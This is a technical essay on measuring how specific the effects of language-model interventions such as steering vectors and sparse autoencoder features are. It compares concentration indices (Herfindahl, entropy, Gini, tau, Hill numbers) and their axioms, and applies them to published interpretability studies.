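Kvålseth credits Hall and Tideman with this principle, while Ahern and colleagues credit ecologists and write that economists left it out of their standard axioms. Hannah and Kay's seven criteria do not include it. Kvålseth thinks nobody has given a good reason for it, and proposes a different axiom called value validity, under which a profile halfway between perfectly even and fully concentrated should score halfway between the two. For example, the Herfindahl index gives two equal shares a score of 0.5 and a single share a score of 1, so value validity requires a score of 0.75 for shares of 0.75 and 0.25, but the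 index gives them 0.625.

An index that obeys the transfer principle cannot satisfy both value validity and replication. Value validity gives a profile with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 a score of 0.75. Replication then requires two copies of that profile, with shares of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, to score half as much, or 0.375. Value validity also gives 0.375 to a profile with one share of 0.375 and three of 0.208, because it lies a sixth of the way from even shares (which score 0.25) to full concentration (which scores 1). But transfers from the second share of the replicated profile to its two smallest shares produce this other profile, and the transfer principle requires such transfers to lower the score.

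### Why the Hill numbers are special

The ecologist Mark Hill described the family of effective numbers that bears his name in 1973. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ p_j^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where the sum covers every concept with a share above zero. At q = 0 it is the number of affected concepts, and at q = 2 it is the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index. The formula breaks down at q = 1, but values of q close to 1 approach exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. As q grows without limit, D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

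Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, proves that these are the only measures with six properties. Suppose D gives a positive number to every list of shares, whatever its length. D is a Hill number of some order if and only if it satisfies all of the following:

- **Symmetry:** the order of the concepts makes no difference.
- **Absence-invariance:** removing a concept with a share of zero makes no difference.
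- **Continuity in positive probabilities:** small changes to shares above zero cause only small changes in D. A share may still cause a jump when it reaches zero, so the plain count qualifies.
- **Normalization:** a single affected concept scores 1.
- **The replication principle:** k copies of a list score k times as much as one.
- **Modular monotonicity:** divide the concepts into groups that have no members in common, and hold each group's total share fixed. If the effects within each group become at least as diverse as before, the diversity of the whole list does not fall.

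Machine-learning papers sometimes state this theorem with other conditions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) lists five, including two about similarity between species, but does not include continuity.

Modular monotonicity, the least familiar condition, excludes some indices that satisfy the other five. One is the reciprocal of Hall and Tideman's index, which ranks the shares from largest to smallest and weights each by its rank. This reciprocal, 2(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …) − 1, is not a Hill number. Suppose "French" has 0.40 of an intervention's effect and animals have the other 0.60. The animals' share could be split between two animals as 0.45 and 0.15, or among three as 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. Each animal group scores 1.5 on its own, so modular monotonicity requires the whole list to score the same in both cases. Instead, it scores 2.4 with two animals and 2.3 with three.

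The proof starts with equal shares. One concept scores 1 by normalization, so n equally affected concepts score n by replication. Next, modular monotonicity implies that a list's overall score depends only on each group's total and score, because swapping one pattern within a group for another with the same score cannot change the overall score.

From this, Leinster shows that scores multiply when one pattern repeats inside another. If a pattern scores 3/2, two copies of it score 3, the same as three equally affected concepts. Suppose we now divide every concept in both lists into sub-concepts, using a second pattern that scores r. The three equal concepts then score 3r, so the two copies must also score 3r, and one copy scores 3r/2. Continuity extends the argument to scores that are not fractions.

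Multiplication and the rule about groups together force the score to behave like an average. Leinster then applies an earlier theorem in the book, which shows that the only averages with the required properties are the power means, a family that includes the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means. What they average here is 1/p_j, with each concept weighted by its share:

D_q = (Σ p_j (1/p_j)^(1−q))^(1/(1−q)),

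which simplifies to Hill's formula. A concept with a share of 0.25 has a reciprocal of 4, the number of concepts there would be if all of them had that share. For shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the reciprocals are 1.33 and 4. Their ordinary mean is 2 (q = 0), their geometric mean is 1.75 (q = 1), their harmonic mean is 1.6 (q = 2), and the smaller of the two is 1.33 (q = ∞).

The theorem also allows negative orders, which make poor diversity measures. At q = −1, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an effective number of 3.3, although only two concepts changed. Leinster excludes these orders by requiring that no list of shares score higher than equal shares on the same concepts. Adding the transfer principle, which is not among the six conditions, also excludes q = 0, because a count ignores how large the effects are, and q = ∞, because the largest share stays the same when effect moves between smaller ones.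 All positive, finite orders satisfy both added requirements.

The axioms therefore do not determine q, and the choice of q can reverse a conclusion. Ahern and colleagues studied American employment from 1990 to 2020. The effective number of firms in the average industry fell from 46.8 to about 30 with q = 2, so concentration rose, but it increased from 649.9 to 693.2 with q = 1, so concentration fell slightly. In ecology, Leinster used published data on marine life at 16 sites off Norway to compare all 120 pairs of sites, and the choice of q changed which site was more diverse in at least 53 of them.

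An additional axiom can determine the order q, but it may make sense in only one subject. In *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, Abe (2026) derives a sum of squares (q = 2) to measure how concentrated voting power is. One of the axioms is a rule for averaging over groups of voters who can pass a proposal, weighted by how far the groups overlap. Effects on concepts have no obvious equivalent of these groups, so Abe's result gives no reason to prefer q = 2 for interventions.

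### Which axioms suit interventions

*The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* argues against the axiomatic approach as a whole. It claims that nobody can choose between concentration measures by their intrinsic properties alone, because a measure is valuable only if theory or evidence connects it to competition. Similarly, a specificity score is useful only if it reflects side effects that matter. But axioms can still rule out scores that go wrong in simple cases.

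Scale invariance suits a specificity score, provided that the researcher reports efficacy separately. Continuity does too, because measured effects always contain some error, but a cutoff that sets small effects to zero makes the score discontinuous. Suppose an intervention changes its target by 1.0 and 66 other concepts by 0.149 each. With a cutoff of 0.15, the target's share of the total effect is 1.00. If the side effects were 0.151 each, the share would be 0.09.

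Whether a score should ignore unaffected concepts matters mainly when interventions are scored on different lists of concepts. If every intervention is scored on the same 67 behaviours, as in Ong and colleagues' study, either kind of index can rank them. If the lists differ in length, an index that counts unaffected concepts is easy to inflate by adding more of them. Adding 90 unaffected concepts to the ten in the dog table would raise the Gini index from 0.64 to 0.96 but leave the Herfindahl index at 0.39.

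Leaving 90 more concepts unaffected is evidence of specificity if those concepts were plausible side effects, but the Gini index rises just as much if they were not. It seems better to use a score that ignores zeros and to publish the concept list with it. Such a score will still count unaffected concepts whose measured effects are nonzero only because of noise.

The replication principle matters if people will read the score as a number of concepts. A Hill number of any order is 4 for an intervention that changes four concepts equally and 8 for one that changes eight equally. The Shannon entropy rises only from 2 bits to 3, which understates the difference. But the principle assumes that the copies are different concepts. If someone extends the list by adding "canine" for "dog", "feline" for "cat" and so on, the effective number doubles although the intervention has not changed.

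The transfer principle depends on what the researcher is worried about. Compare two dog vectors with these shares:

| Vector | dog (target) | wolf | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

By the transfer principle, B is less concentrated, which suits someone who wants few side effects. Someone who worries about badly damaging one ability would prefer B because its largest side effect is smaller. A third researcher might care only about the total side effect, which is 0.40 for both.

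Symmetry, which requires a score to stay the same when two concepts swap shares of the effect, is the doubtful axiom. A competition regulator can measure how far one firm dominates a market without considering which firm it is, but a specificity score should also reflect which concept the intervention targets. Suppose an intervention targets "dog" and affects only "dog" and "wolf", and the share of "dog" rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. The intervention becomes more specific at each step, yet the Herfindahl index falls from 0.68 to 0.50 and then returns to 0.68. Any index that satisfies both symmetry and the transfer principle must also fall and then rise, because the first step makes the shares more even and the second makes them less even.

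Calculating more indices of the same kind does not show which concept changed most. Leinster proves that the Hill numbers of all orders together determine the full list of shares, but not which share belongs to which species. A researcher could therefore publish every Hill number of a profile without revealing whether the dog vector had mainly changed "dog" or "wolf".

Symmetry makes sense when an intervention has no target. Someone who switches off an unlabelled sparse autoencoder feature may want to know how many concepts it affects, regardless of which ones. When there is a target, the score could still be symmetric among the off-target concepts, so that a side effect on "wolf" counts as much as an equally large one on "French".

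## How the standard indices behave: Herfindahl, entropy, Gini, tau and the largest share

The five standard indices below score an effect profile using only its list of shares. They differ in how much weight they give to small effects and in whether the length of the concept list changes the score. Either difference can change which of two interventions looks more specific.

### Formulas and plain readings

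In this table, n is the number of concepts on the list, p_max is the largest share, p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last column gives the result for the dog vector.

| Index | Formula | Even spread | Single concept | Dog vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl | Σ p_j² | 1/n | 1 | 0.39 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ p_j ln p_j | ln n | 0 | 1.45 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 − H/ln n | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
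| Gini | Σ (2k − n − 1) p₍ₖ₎ / n | 0 | 1 − 1/n | 0.64 |
| Tau | Σ (1 − p_j/p_max) / (n − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Largest share | p_max | 1/n | 1 | 0.60 |

The Herfindahl index is the probability that two tiny, equal pieces of a vector's total effect, picked at random, fall on the same concept. For the dog vector, this probability is 0.39. Leinster interprets its reciprocal as the average number of pairs one has to draw to get a matching pair, which is about 2.6 for the dog vector.

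Entropy (H) measures the uncertainty about which concept a randomly picked piece fell on. It is the only index in the table that falls as concentration rises. Normalised entropy divides H by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so it rises with concentration like the others.

Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, writes the Gini index as the average gap between the effects on two concepts, divided by twice the average effect. For the dog vector, the average effect is 0.40 and the average gap between two concepts drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is 0.51, so the index is 0.51/0.80, or 0.64. On a list of ten concepts, a perfectly specific intervention scores 0.90 rather than 1.

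Tau and the largest share are common in genetics. *SPECS* (Everaert, Volders and colleagues, 2020) lists both among the scores for finding genes active in only one tissue. Geneticists call the largest share the tissue specificity index. Tau measures how far the other concepts fall short of the most affected one. On average, the nine other concepts on the dog list change 7% as much as "dog" does, so tau is 0.93.

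Tau's formula seems to use the whole profile, but the details cancel out. Since the shares add up to 1, the ratios p_j/p_max add up to 1/p_max, and the formula becomes

τ = (n − 1/p_max) / (n − 1).

On a fixed list of concepts, tau therefore ranks interventions exactly as the largest share does. If the largest share stays the same, neither index changes when the side effects fall on nine concepts instead of one.

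Hill numbers put three of these indices on one scale:

H = ln D₁, Herfindahl = 1/D₂, p_max = 1/D_∞.

For the dog vector, the effective number of concepts is 10 at order 0, 4.3 at order 1, 2.6 at order 2 and 1.7 at order infinity. Leinster proves that Hill numbers never rise as the order increases, and that they stay level only when all the affected concepts have equal shares. A steep fall just above order 0 means many shares are tiny. Leinster's example is the great apes, which belong to eight species, although 99.99% of individuals are human. The effective number of species is 8 at order 0 and close to 1 at nearly every other order.

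Leinster recommends plotting the Hill number at every order, partly because a researcher who publishes only one order can pick the one that best supports the conclusion they want. This plot does not show the Gini index, which, unlike the Hill numbers, depends on how many unaffected concepts are on the list.

### Which axioms each index meets

All the indices in the table satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and continuity. They differ on the remaining properties:

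| Index | Transfers lower concentration | Adding unaffected concepts has no effect | Copying the list has no effect | k copies divide the score by k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropy | yes | yes | no | no, but k copies multiply exp(H) by k |
| Normalised entropy | yes | no | no | no |
| Gini | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tau | sometimes | no | no | no |
| Largest share | sometimes | yes | no | yes |

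A transfer from a larger share to a smaller one lowers tau and the largest share only when it moves effect away from a concept that is affected more than every other. Any other such transfer leaves both unchanged.

These results assume that the shares come from absolute effects. Squaring the effects first can violate the transfer principle. Kurtosis, Σx⁴/(Σx²)², one of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compare, is the Herfindahl index of squared effects. In their counterexample, the effects are 0.3, 1 and 2. Moving 0.01 from the middle effect to the smallest should lower concentration, but the index rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The transfer reduces the sum of squares, so the square of the largest effect, which hasn't changed, becomes a larger share of that sum.

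Hurley and Rickard encourage the use of the Gini index because it alone met all six of their criteria. In second place is the Hoyer measure,

(√n − 1/√(Σ p_j²)) / (√n − 1),

which fails only Cloning. It is the Herfindahl index rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so on a fixed list the two always give the same ranking.

Hurley and Rickard's comparison includes the square root of the Herfindahl index, which they mark as failing three of their six criteria. They are mistaken in reporting that adding the same amount to every effect need not lower the score, because scale invariance and the transfer principle together require that it does. In their own test case, where effects of 1, 3 and 5 each grow by 0.5, the score falls from 0.657 to 0.637. They also report that Shannon entropy fails all six criteria, but they calculate it from squared effects and don't reverse its sign, so it rises with evenness.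 The entropy of the shares, with its sign reversed, meets the same four criteria as the Herfindahl index.

The Gini index therefore does better than both only on Cloning and Babies, the two criteria that compare lists of different lengths. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning arguable for some applications, and note that the Hoyer measure does as well as the Gini index when the number of items is fixed. If the lists differ in length, a researcher can raise the score of an index that meets Babies by adding irrelevant concepts. An index that meets Cloning gives an intervention that changes two concepts out of ten the same score as one that changes twenty out of a hundred.

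Like the Gini index, the Theil index (which economists calculate as ln n − H) meets all six criteria, but it was not one of the fifteen measures.

### What happens when the list gets longer

Suppose an intervention changes "dog" and "wolf" by the same amount and nothing else. One researcher scores the intervention on only those two concepts, another adds eight unaffected concepts, and a third adds sixty-five.

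| Concepts on the list | Gini | Normalised entropy | Tau | Herfindahl | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

By the first three indices, the same intervention goes from completely unspecific to highly specific as unaffected concepts are added to the list. The reason is easiest to see for normalised entropy, where H stays at ln 2 (0.69) while the maximum it is divided by grows from ln 2 to ln 10 and then to ln 67. For the Gini index, G, adding m unaffected concepts to a list of n multiplies 1 − G by n/(n + m), so going from two concepts to ten reduces 1 − G from 1 to 0.2.

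This can put interventions in the wrong order. On the list of 67, the dog-and-wolf intervention has a Gini index of 0.97, higher than the 0.90 that a perfectly specific intervention gets on a list of ten. Dividing the Gini index by its maximum, 1 − 1/n, would give every perfectly specific intervention a score of 1. But the dog-and-wolf intervention's score would still rise from 0 to 0.89 to 0.98 as the list grows, as it does with tau.

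The Herfindahl index stays at 0.50 only if the measured effects on the added concepts are exactly zero. If "dog" and "wolf" each change by 1.0 and every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected index is about 0.38 on the list of ten and 0.10 on the list of 67. The Herfindahl index therefore also drifts as the list grows, but in the opposite direction, and more prompts can reduce the measurement error that causes this drift.

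### Rank reversals and Lorenz curves

Two indices can also disagree about profiles measured on the same list, as with the following three profiles on ten concepts. Profile A is the dog vector's. Profile B has two shares of 0.50 and eight of zero. Profile C has one share of 0.55 and nine of 0.05.

| Index | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl | 0.387 | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| Gini | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
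| Entropy (lower = more concentrated) | 1.45 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| Tau | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.909 |
| Largest share | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

B is more concentrated than C by the Herfindahl index, the Gini index and entropy, but less concentrated by tau and the largest share. A is more concentrated than C by all five indices.

Lorenz curves explain the difference. The American economist Max Lorenz introduced them in 1905 to show inequality. A Lorenz curve is like the concentration curve described earlier, except that the running total starts from the least affected concept. If all the effects are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more concentrated the effects, the further the curve sags below it, and the Gini index is twice the area between the two. These are some of the running totals for the three profiles:

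| Concepts counted, least affected first | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's curve is below C's until they meet at the end. B's curve starts below C's but is above it at nine concepts, so the two cross.

Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved that if one curve is never above another, a series of transfers from larger to smaller shares can turn the more concentrated profile into the less concentrated one. Every index that obeys the transfer principle must then rank the two profiles the same way. This ordering is called *majorisation*. *Diversity in Choice as Majorization* (2024) calls a diversity index Schur-concave if it never ranks the more concentrated of two such profiles as more diverse. Its examples include Shannon entropy, the Rényi entropies (the logarithms of the Hill numbers) and the Gini-Simpson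 index, which is 1 minus the Herfindahl index and is unrelated to the Gini index above. Tau and the largest share can each give both profiles the same value when the other indices differ, but they can't reverse the order.

When the curves cross, at least one pair of sensible indices will give opposite rankings, according to *Lorenz curves interpretations of the Bruss-Duerinckx theorem for resource dependent branching processes* (2017), which draws on work by the economist Anthony Atkinson. The Hill numbers show where the ranking of B and C changes. B has an effective number of 2 at every order. C's falls from 10 at order 0 to 5.3 at order 1, 3.1 at order 2 and 1.8 at order infinity, passing 2 at an order of about 7.3. C therefore counts as more concentrated than B only if the index gives almost all the weight to the largest share.

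Sorting the shares makes more profiles comparable. *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders* (2026) also studies an ordering that keeps each share in its original position. One example compares (0.40, 0.10, 0.45, 0.05) with (0.15, 0.45, 0.10, 0.30). The running totals of the unsorted lists cross, so neither list ranks above the other. Once both are sorted, the first is more concentrated by any index that obeys the transfer principle.

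The more useful ranking of B and C depends on which side effects the researcher cares about. Suppose "dog" is the target and has the largest share in C and one of the two equal shares in B. In B, one other concept changes as much as "dog" does. In C, nine other concepts each change one eleventh as much as "dog" does. C has the smaller total side effect, 0.45 compared with 0.50, but B has fewer side effects.

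Measurement limits can also make an intervention look more specific than it is. If "dog" changes by 1.0 point in C, each of the nine side effects is about 0.09 points, slightly less than Ong and colleagues could typically detect. A significance threshold might remove all nine, and C would then look perfectly specific by every index.

### Where these indices appear in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers already use most of these indices, but seldom to score the effects of an intervention. They more often use them to measure how selectively a neuron or feature activates. The ablation of French-text neurons showed that this differs from measuring how specific an intervention's effects are.

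*TopK Language Models* (2025) scores neurons by token entropy. It adds up a neuron's activation on each token in the vocabulary, converts the totals to shares and calculates their entropy. A low value is meant to show that the neuron responds to only a few tokens. But the formula divides each total by the length of the text, not by the number of times the token occurs, so common tokens get larger shares. If a neuron responds equally to two tokens and one is nine times as common, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 instead of 0.69, so the neuron looks more selective than it is.

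*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) describes a related score, which identifies language-specific neurons by the entropy of their activations across languages. In the paper's ablation, switching off 14,304 neurons classed as language-agnostic, about 1% of the total, reduced code generation performance to zero in all five programming languages. Relative to the original performance, the effect is equal across the languages, so its Herfindahl index is 0.20, the minimum for five languages.

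Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, come closer to measuring effects. They use the model's weights to calculate how much each sparse autoencoder feature directly raises or lowers every token's score. From these values they calculate 23 candidate measures of whether the feature has a clear meaning, including entropy, the Gini index and top-mass scores. A top-mass score is the fraction of the total positive score that belongs to the highest-scoring tokens. When only the top token is counted, this is the largest share of the positive total.

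Liu and Deng kept three measures that were only moderately correlated: the entropy of the top 100 tokens, how similarly the top ten tokens are spelled, and how similar their representations are in the model. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests. To check that the tests predict real effects, Liu and Deng compared the effects of ablating features that passed and features of similar size that failed. Ablating the passing feature changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This supports using the three tests together, but it does not show that low entropy alone predicts a concentrated effect, because the comparison was based on how much the top token's score changed.

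Liu and Deng's entropy also differs from the entropy of shares because they convert token scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Their entropy is therefore not scale-invariant. With scores of 2 and 1, the softmax entropy is 0.58. Doubling both scores reduces it to 0.37, whereas the entropy of the shares stays at 0.64. If a researcher used softmax on an effect profile, a stronger intervention would look more specific even if every effect had grown by the same factor.

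Other papers use effective numbers. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder to give each of a chosen set of concepts, such as "birth city", its own feature. It measures how well this works by the effective number of features per concept at order 1 and by the largest feature's share. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the effective number at order 2 to measure how many of four language models use a given feature. The result is 4 if all four use it equally often and 1 if only one does. These indices are computed over features in the first paper and over models in the second, not over concepts. A concept with a single feature to itself could still be hard to change in isolation, because steering with that feature might affect other concepts.

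Whether a high Gini index is desirable depends on what it measures. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), a higher Gini index of neuron activations went with better performance in agents that learn by trial and error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats a high value as a fault. In one common type of sparse autoencoder, the most active 10% of features accounted for about 86% of all activation, and the Gini index was 0.903. An alternative design reduced it to 0.670 and left only about 3% of features unused. The index is useful here because unused features are the problem, and each one adds a zero that raises the index.

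Balogh also wants a low Gini index, here for how strongly a sparse autoencoder's features respond to small edits of a text, such as a changed number or an added "not". Adding the index to the training objective lowered it by 0.23 to 0.29 in three models. Balogh warns that a low value can also mean that every response is equally weak, so the paper also reports the average of the weakest fifth of responses.

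Ong and colleagues calculated an effective number of 4.6 to 4.9 for steering side effects. This number is a participation ratio, which has the same formula as the Hill number of order 2. They also report that a single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in their matrix. If the shares were shares of variance, the Herfindahl index would be at least 0.64², or 0.41, and the effective number would be at most 2.4. The participation ratio must therefore have been calculated from some other quantity, perhaps the matrix's singular values, whose squares are proportional to the variance each pattern explains. An effective number is hard to interpret unless researchers state exactly what they divided into shares.

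## Making the score depend on the intended concept

Suppose a researcher builds a vector to make a model write in French, but it makes the model write in German and changes nothing else. "German" has a share of 1 and "French" a share of 0. Symmetric indices don't depend on which concept changed, so they all give this failure the same score as a perfectly specific intervention. For example, the Herfindahl index, tau and the largest share are all 1.

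### Vectors that also move the target's rival

Real interventions seldom miss the intended concept completely. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built vectors for two moral theories: act utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that does most for overall well-being, and Kantian deontology, in which the principle behind an act decides whether it is right. They computed each vector from the difference between a model's activations under an instruction to apply the theory and under a neutral instruction. They then steered three open-weight models answering moral dilemmas, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

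When the prompt asked for one theory, that theory's score rose and the other's fell. The two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores alike, whichever theory they were built for. Xu and Sun measure this by comparing the two vectors on the same score:

specificity for t = Y_t(vector for t) − Y_t(vector for the rival),

where Y_t is the score for theory t. Averaged over the two theories, specificity stayed below 1/12 of a point in every model in the main experiment. At the lower of two strengths, a fifth to more than half of the pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word.

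The two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and the part that distinguished them made up only 5 to 8% of their squared length. The shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and at twice its natural strength each moved the text towards its own tone. The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, but the strongest version of the test gave the same result on 24 more.

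A researcher who measured only the target could easily miss this problem. Gangloff steered 53 mathematical concepts one at a time, and at the most effective setting 91% of them moved in the intended direction. But in the test described earlier, many other concepts usually moved more than the steered one. A score therefore has to compare the target with other concepts, including its closest rivals.

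### Share, ratio and distance from the ideal profile

The simplest score that depends on the target is the target's own share, p_t. It is 0.60 for the dog vector and 0 for the vector meant to produce French. Like the symmetric indices, it does not account for how closely a side effect is related to the target.

Some researchers instead divide the target's effect by the sum of all the other effects. This target-to-rest ratio is

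r = p_t / (1 − p_t),

or 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the dog vector. It ranks interventions exactly as the target share does, but it has no upper limit. A share of 0.90 gives a ratio of 9, and a share of 0.99 gives 99. This makes averages misleading. If one feature has a target share of 0.99 and another has 0.20, their average ratio is about 50, which hides the poor result. Their average share is 0.60.

Both scores fall as concepts are added to the list, unless the intervention has no effect on the added concepts. Suppose an intervention changes its target by 1.0 and every other concept by 0.1. On a list of ten concepts, the target share is 0.53 and the ratio is 1.1. On a list of 67, they fall to 0.13 and 0.15. Dividing by the average of the other effects instead of their sum gives 10 on both lists, but then adding unaffected concepts raises the score, as with the Gini index.

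*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a similar ratio, called steering efficiency, which divides the gain in the target's probability by a measure of collateral change in the model's output. This ratio also has no upper limit, so a very small denominator can produce a very high score.

Geneticists have a more elaborate method, which compares a gene's activity across tissues with an ideal profile in which only one tissue is active. Everaert and colleagues give the formula. For an effect profile p and an ideal profile e, in which the target has a share of 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

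JS = H((p + e)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(e),

where H is the entropy, here in bits. The distance is the square root of JS, and the score is 1 minus the distance. An intervention that changes only its target scores 1, and one that leaves its target alone scores 0.

The formula uses every share, but the off-target ones cancel out:

1. The ideal profile has no uncertainty, so H(e) = 0.
2. In the average of the two profiles, the target has a share of (1 + p_t)/2 and every other concept has p_j/2.
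3. The off-target concepts contribute ½Σ(−p_j log₂ p_j) + ½(1 − p_t) to the entropy of that average. The sum is exactly their contribution to ½H(p), which the formula subtracts.

What remains is

JS = 1 + ½p_t log₂ p_t − ½(1 + p_t) log₂(1 + p_t).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence depends only on the target share and falls as that share rises. For the dog vector, the divergence is 0.236, the distance is 0.49 and the score is 0.51. The Jensen-Shannon score therefore ranks interventions in the same order as the target share, and it is the same for one large side effect as for many small ones with the same total.

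Everaert and colleagues describe a last step in which the geneticist calculates the score for every tissue and keeps the highest. That suits a search for genes that are specific to some tissue, no matter which. For interventions, this step would again discard the intended concept and rank profiles by their largest share, as tau does.

### Adding the spread of the side effects

The chain rule of entropy shows what the target share leaves out. Let q_j = p_j/(1 − p_t) be each off-target concept's share of the total side effect. Since ln p_j = ln(1 − p_t) + ln q_j for these concepts, the entropy of the whole profile splits into two parts:

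H(p) = h(p_t) + (1 − p_t) H(q),

where h(p_t) = −p_t ln p_t − (1 − p_t) ln(1 − p_t). The term h(p_t) is the uncertainty about whether a randomly picked piece of the effect fell on the target. H(q) is the remaining uncertainty about where it fell if it missed.

For the dog vector, this gives 0.67 + 0.40 × 1.95 = 1.45, the entropy calculated earlier. The effective number of off-target concepts is exp(1.95) = 7.0. The other profiles in the table below put all the side effects on "wolf", spread them evenly, or swap the shares of "dog" and "wolf".

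| Profile | Target share | Ratio | Jensen-Shannon score | Total entropy | Effective number of off-target concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog vector | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.45 | 7.0 |
| All side effects on "wolf" | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Side effects spread evenly | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.55 | 9.0 |
| "dog" and "wolf" swapped | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.45 | 3.5 |

The three target-centred scores are identical for the first three profiles, and the total entropy is identical for the first and the last. The target share and the effective number of off-target concepts together distinguish all four profiles. One cannot calculate either number from the other, because any target share below 1 can occur with any spread of side effects.

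It therefore seems best to report both aim and spread, along with the target's effect in its original units. A single score would require a choice of how much weight to give aim relative to spread, which depends on which side effects the researcher is worried about.

The effective number means little when the side effects are tiny. If 66 concepts are unaffected and each measurement has a normally distributed error of the same size, noise alone gives an effective number of about 50. The number is undefined when the intervention has no measured side effects.

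### A test with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the target-to-rest ratio to test sparse autoencoder features. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as news and science). Using these sentences, they trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder for two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some training sets, science and positive sentiment often occurred together, which might keep an autoencoder from separating them.

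For each of the 11 values, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. This gives a table S with a row for each steered feature and a column for each measured value. The two scores are

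selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|,

independence of value i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|.

Both sums leave out every value of the target's own concept, because moving a sentence towards one value, such as news, has to move it away from others, such as fantasy. Selectivity is high when a feature has little effect on other concepts. Independence is high when the features for other concepts have little effect on this one. Woodward's one-to-one sense of specificity includes this second condition, but "specificity" as used here does not.

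The table shows the range of averages over both models and two correlation levels (0.1 and 0.9), and the highest score of any single feature or value. ReLU autoencoders are the simplest design, Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active features, and shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of sentences.

| Autoencoder | Average selectivity | Highest | Average independence | Highest |
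|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.25–0.31 | 0.52 | 0.23–0.32 | 0.62 |
| Top-K | 0.45–0.84 | 1.01 | 0.43–0.76 | 1.25 |
| Shift | 0.29–0.50 | 1.29 | 0.37–0.72 | 1.67 |

A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a target share of 0.20, and a ratio of 0.84 to a share of 0.46. So even with the best design, more than half of the effect typically fell on other concepts.

These figures look somewhat worse than they are because the sum includes so many values. If all 11 values count, the sum has seven terms when the target is a domain and nine when it is a voice or tense, so a feature that changed every value equally would score only 0.14 or 0.11, respectively. At a selectivity of 0.25, the target changed about twice as much as the average value of another concept, and at 0.84 about six to eight times as much.

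Before steering, Mueller and colleagues also calculated an entropy-based disentanglement score. They measured how important each feature was for predicting each concept, converted these values to shares and subtracted their entropy from 1. The scores were high for every kind of sparse autoencoder, so most features carried information about only one concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, but it was not.

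One possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept are not the ones that control it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated influence on the probes' outputs. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

Another possibility is that the features interfere with each other. To test this, the researchers steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). Two features can therefore have additive effects even if each changes several concepts. Because the effects add, a researcher can predict the profile of a pair of features by adding their signed profiles.

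The sentences were simple and both models were small. The probes may also account for some of the side effects. They were accurate on ordinary sentences and performed at chance on the concepts they weren't trained for, but Ong and colleagues found that probes trained on unsteered text agreed poorly with a judge's ratings of steered text.

### Combining success with isolation

Other benchmarks measure success and side effects separately and then combine them. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that represents one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. While the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the part the method identified as the continent with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The cause score is the percentage of such tests in which the answer changes as intended,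 here from Europe to Asia.

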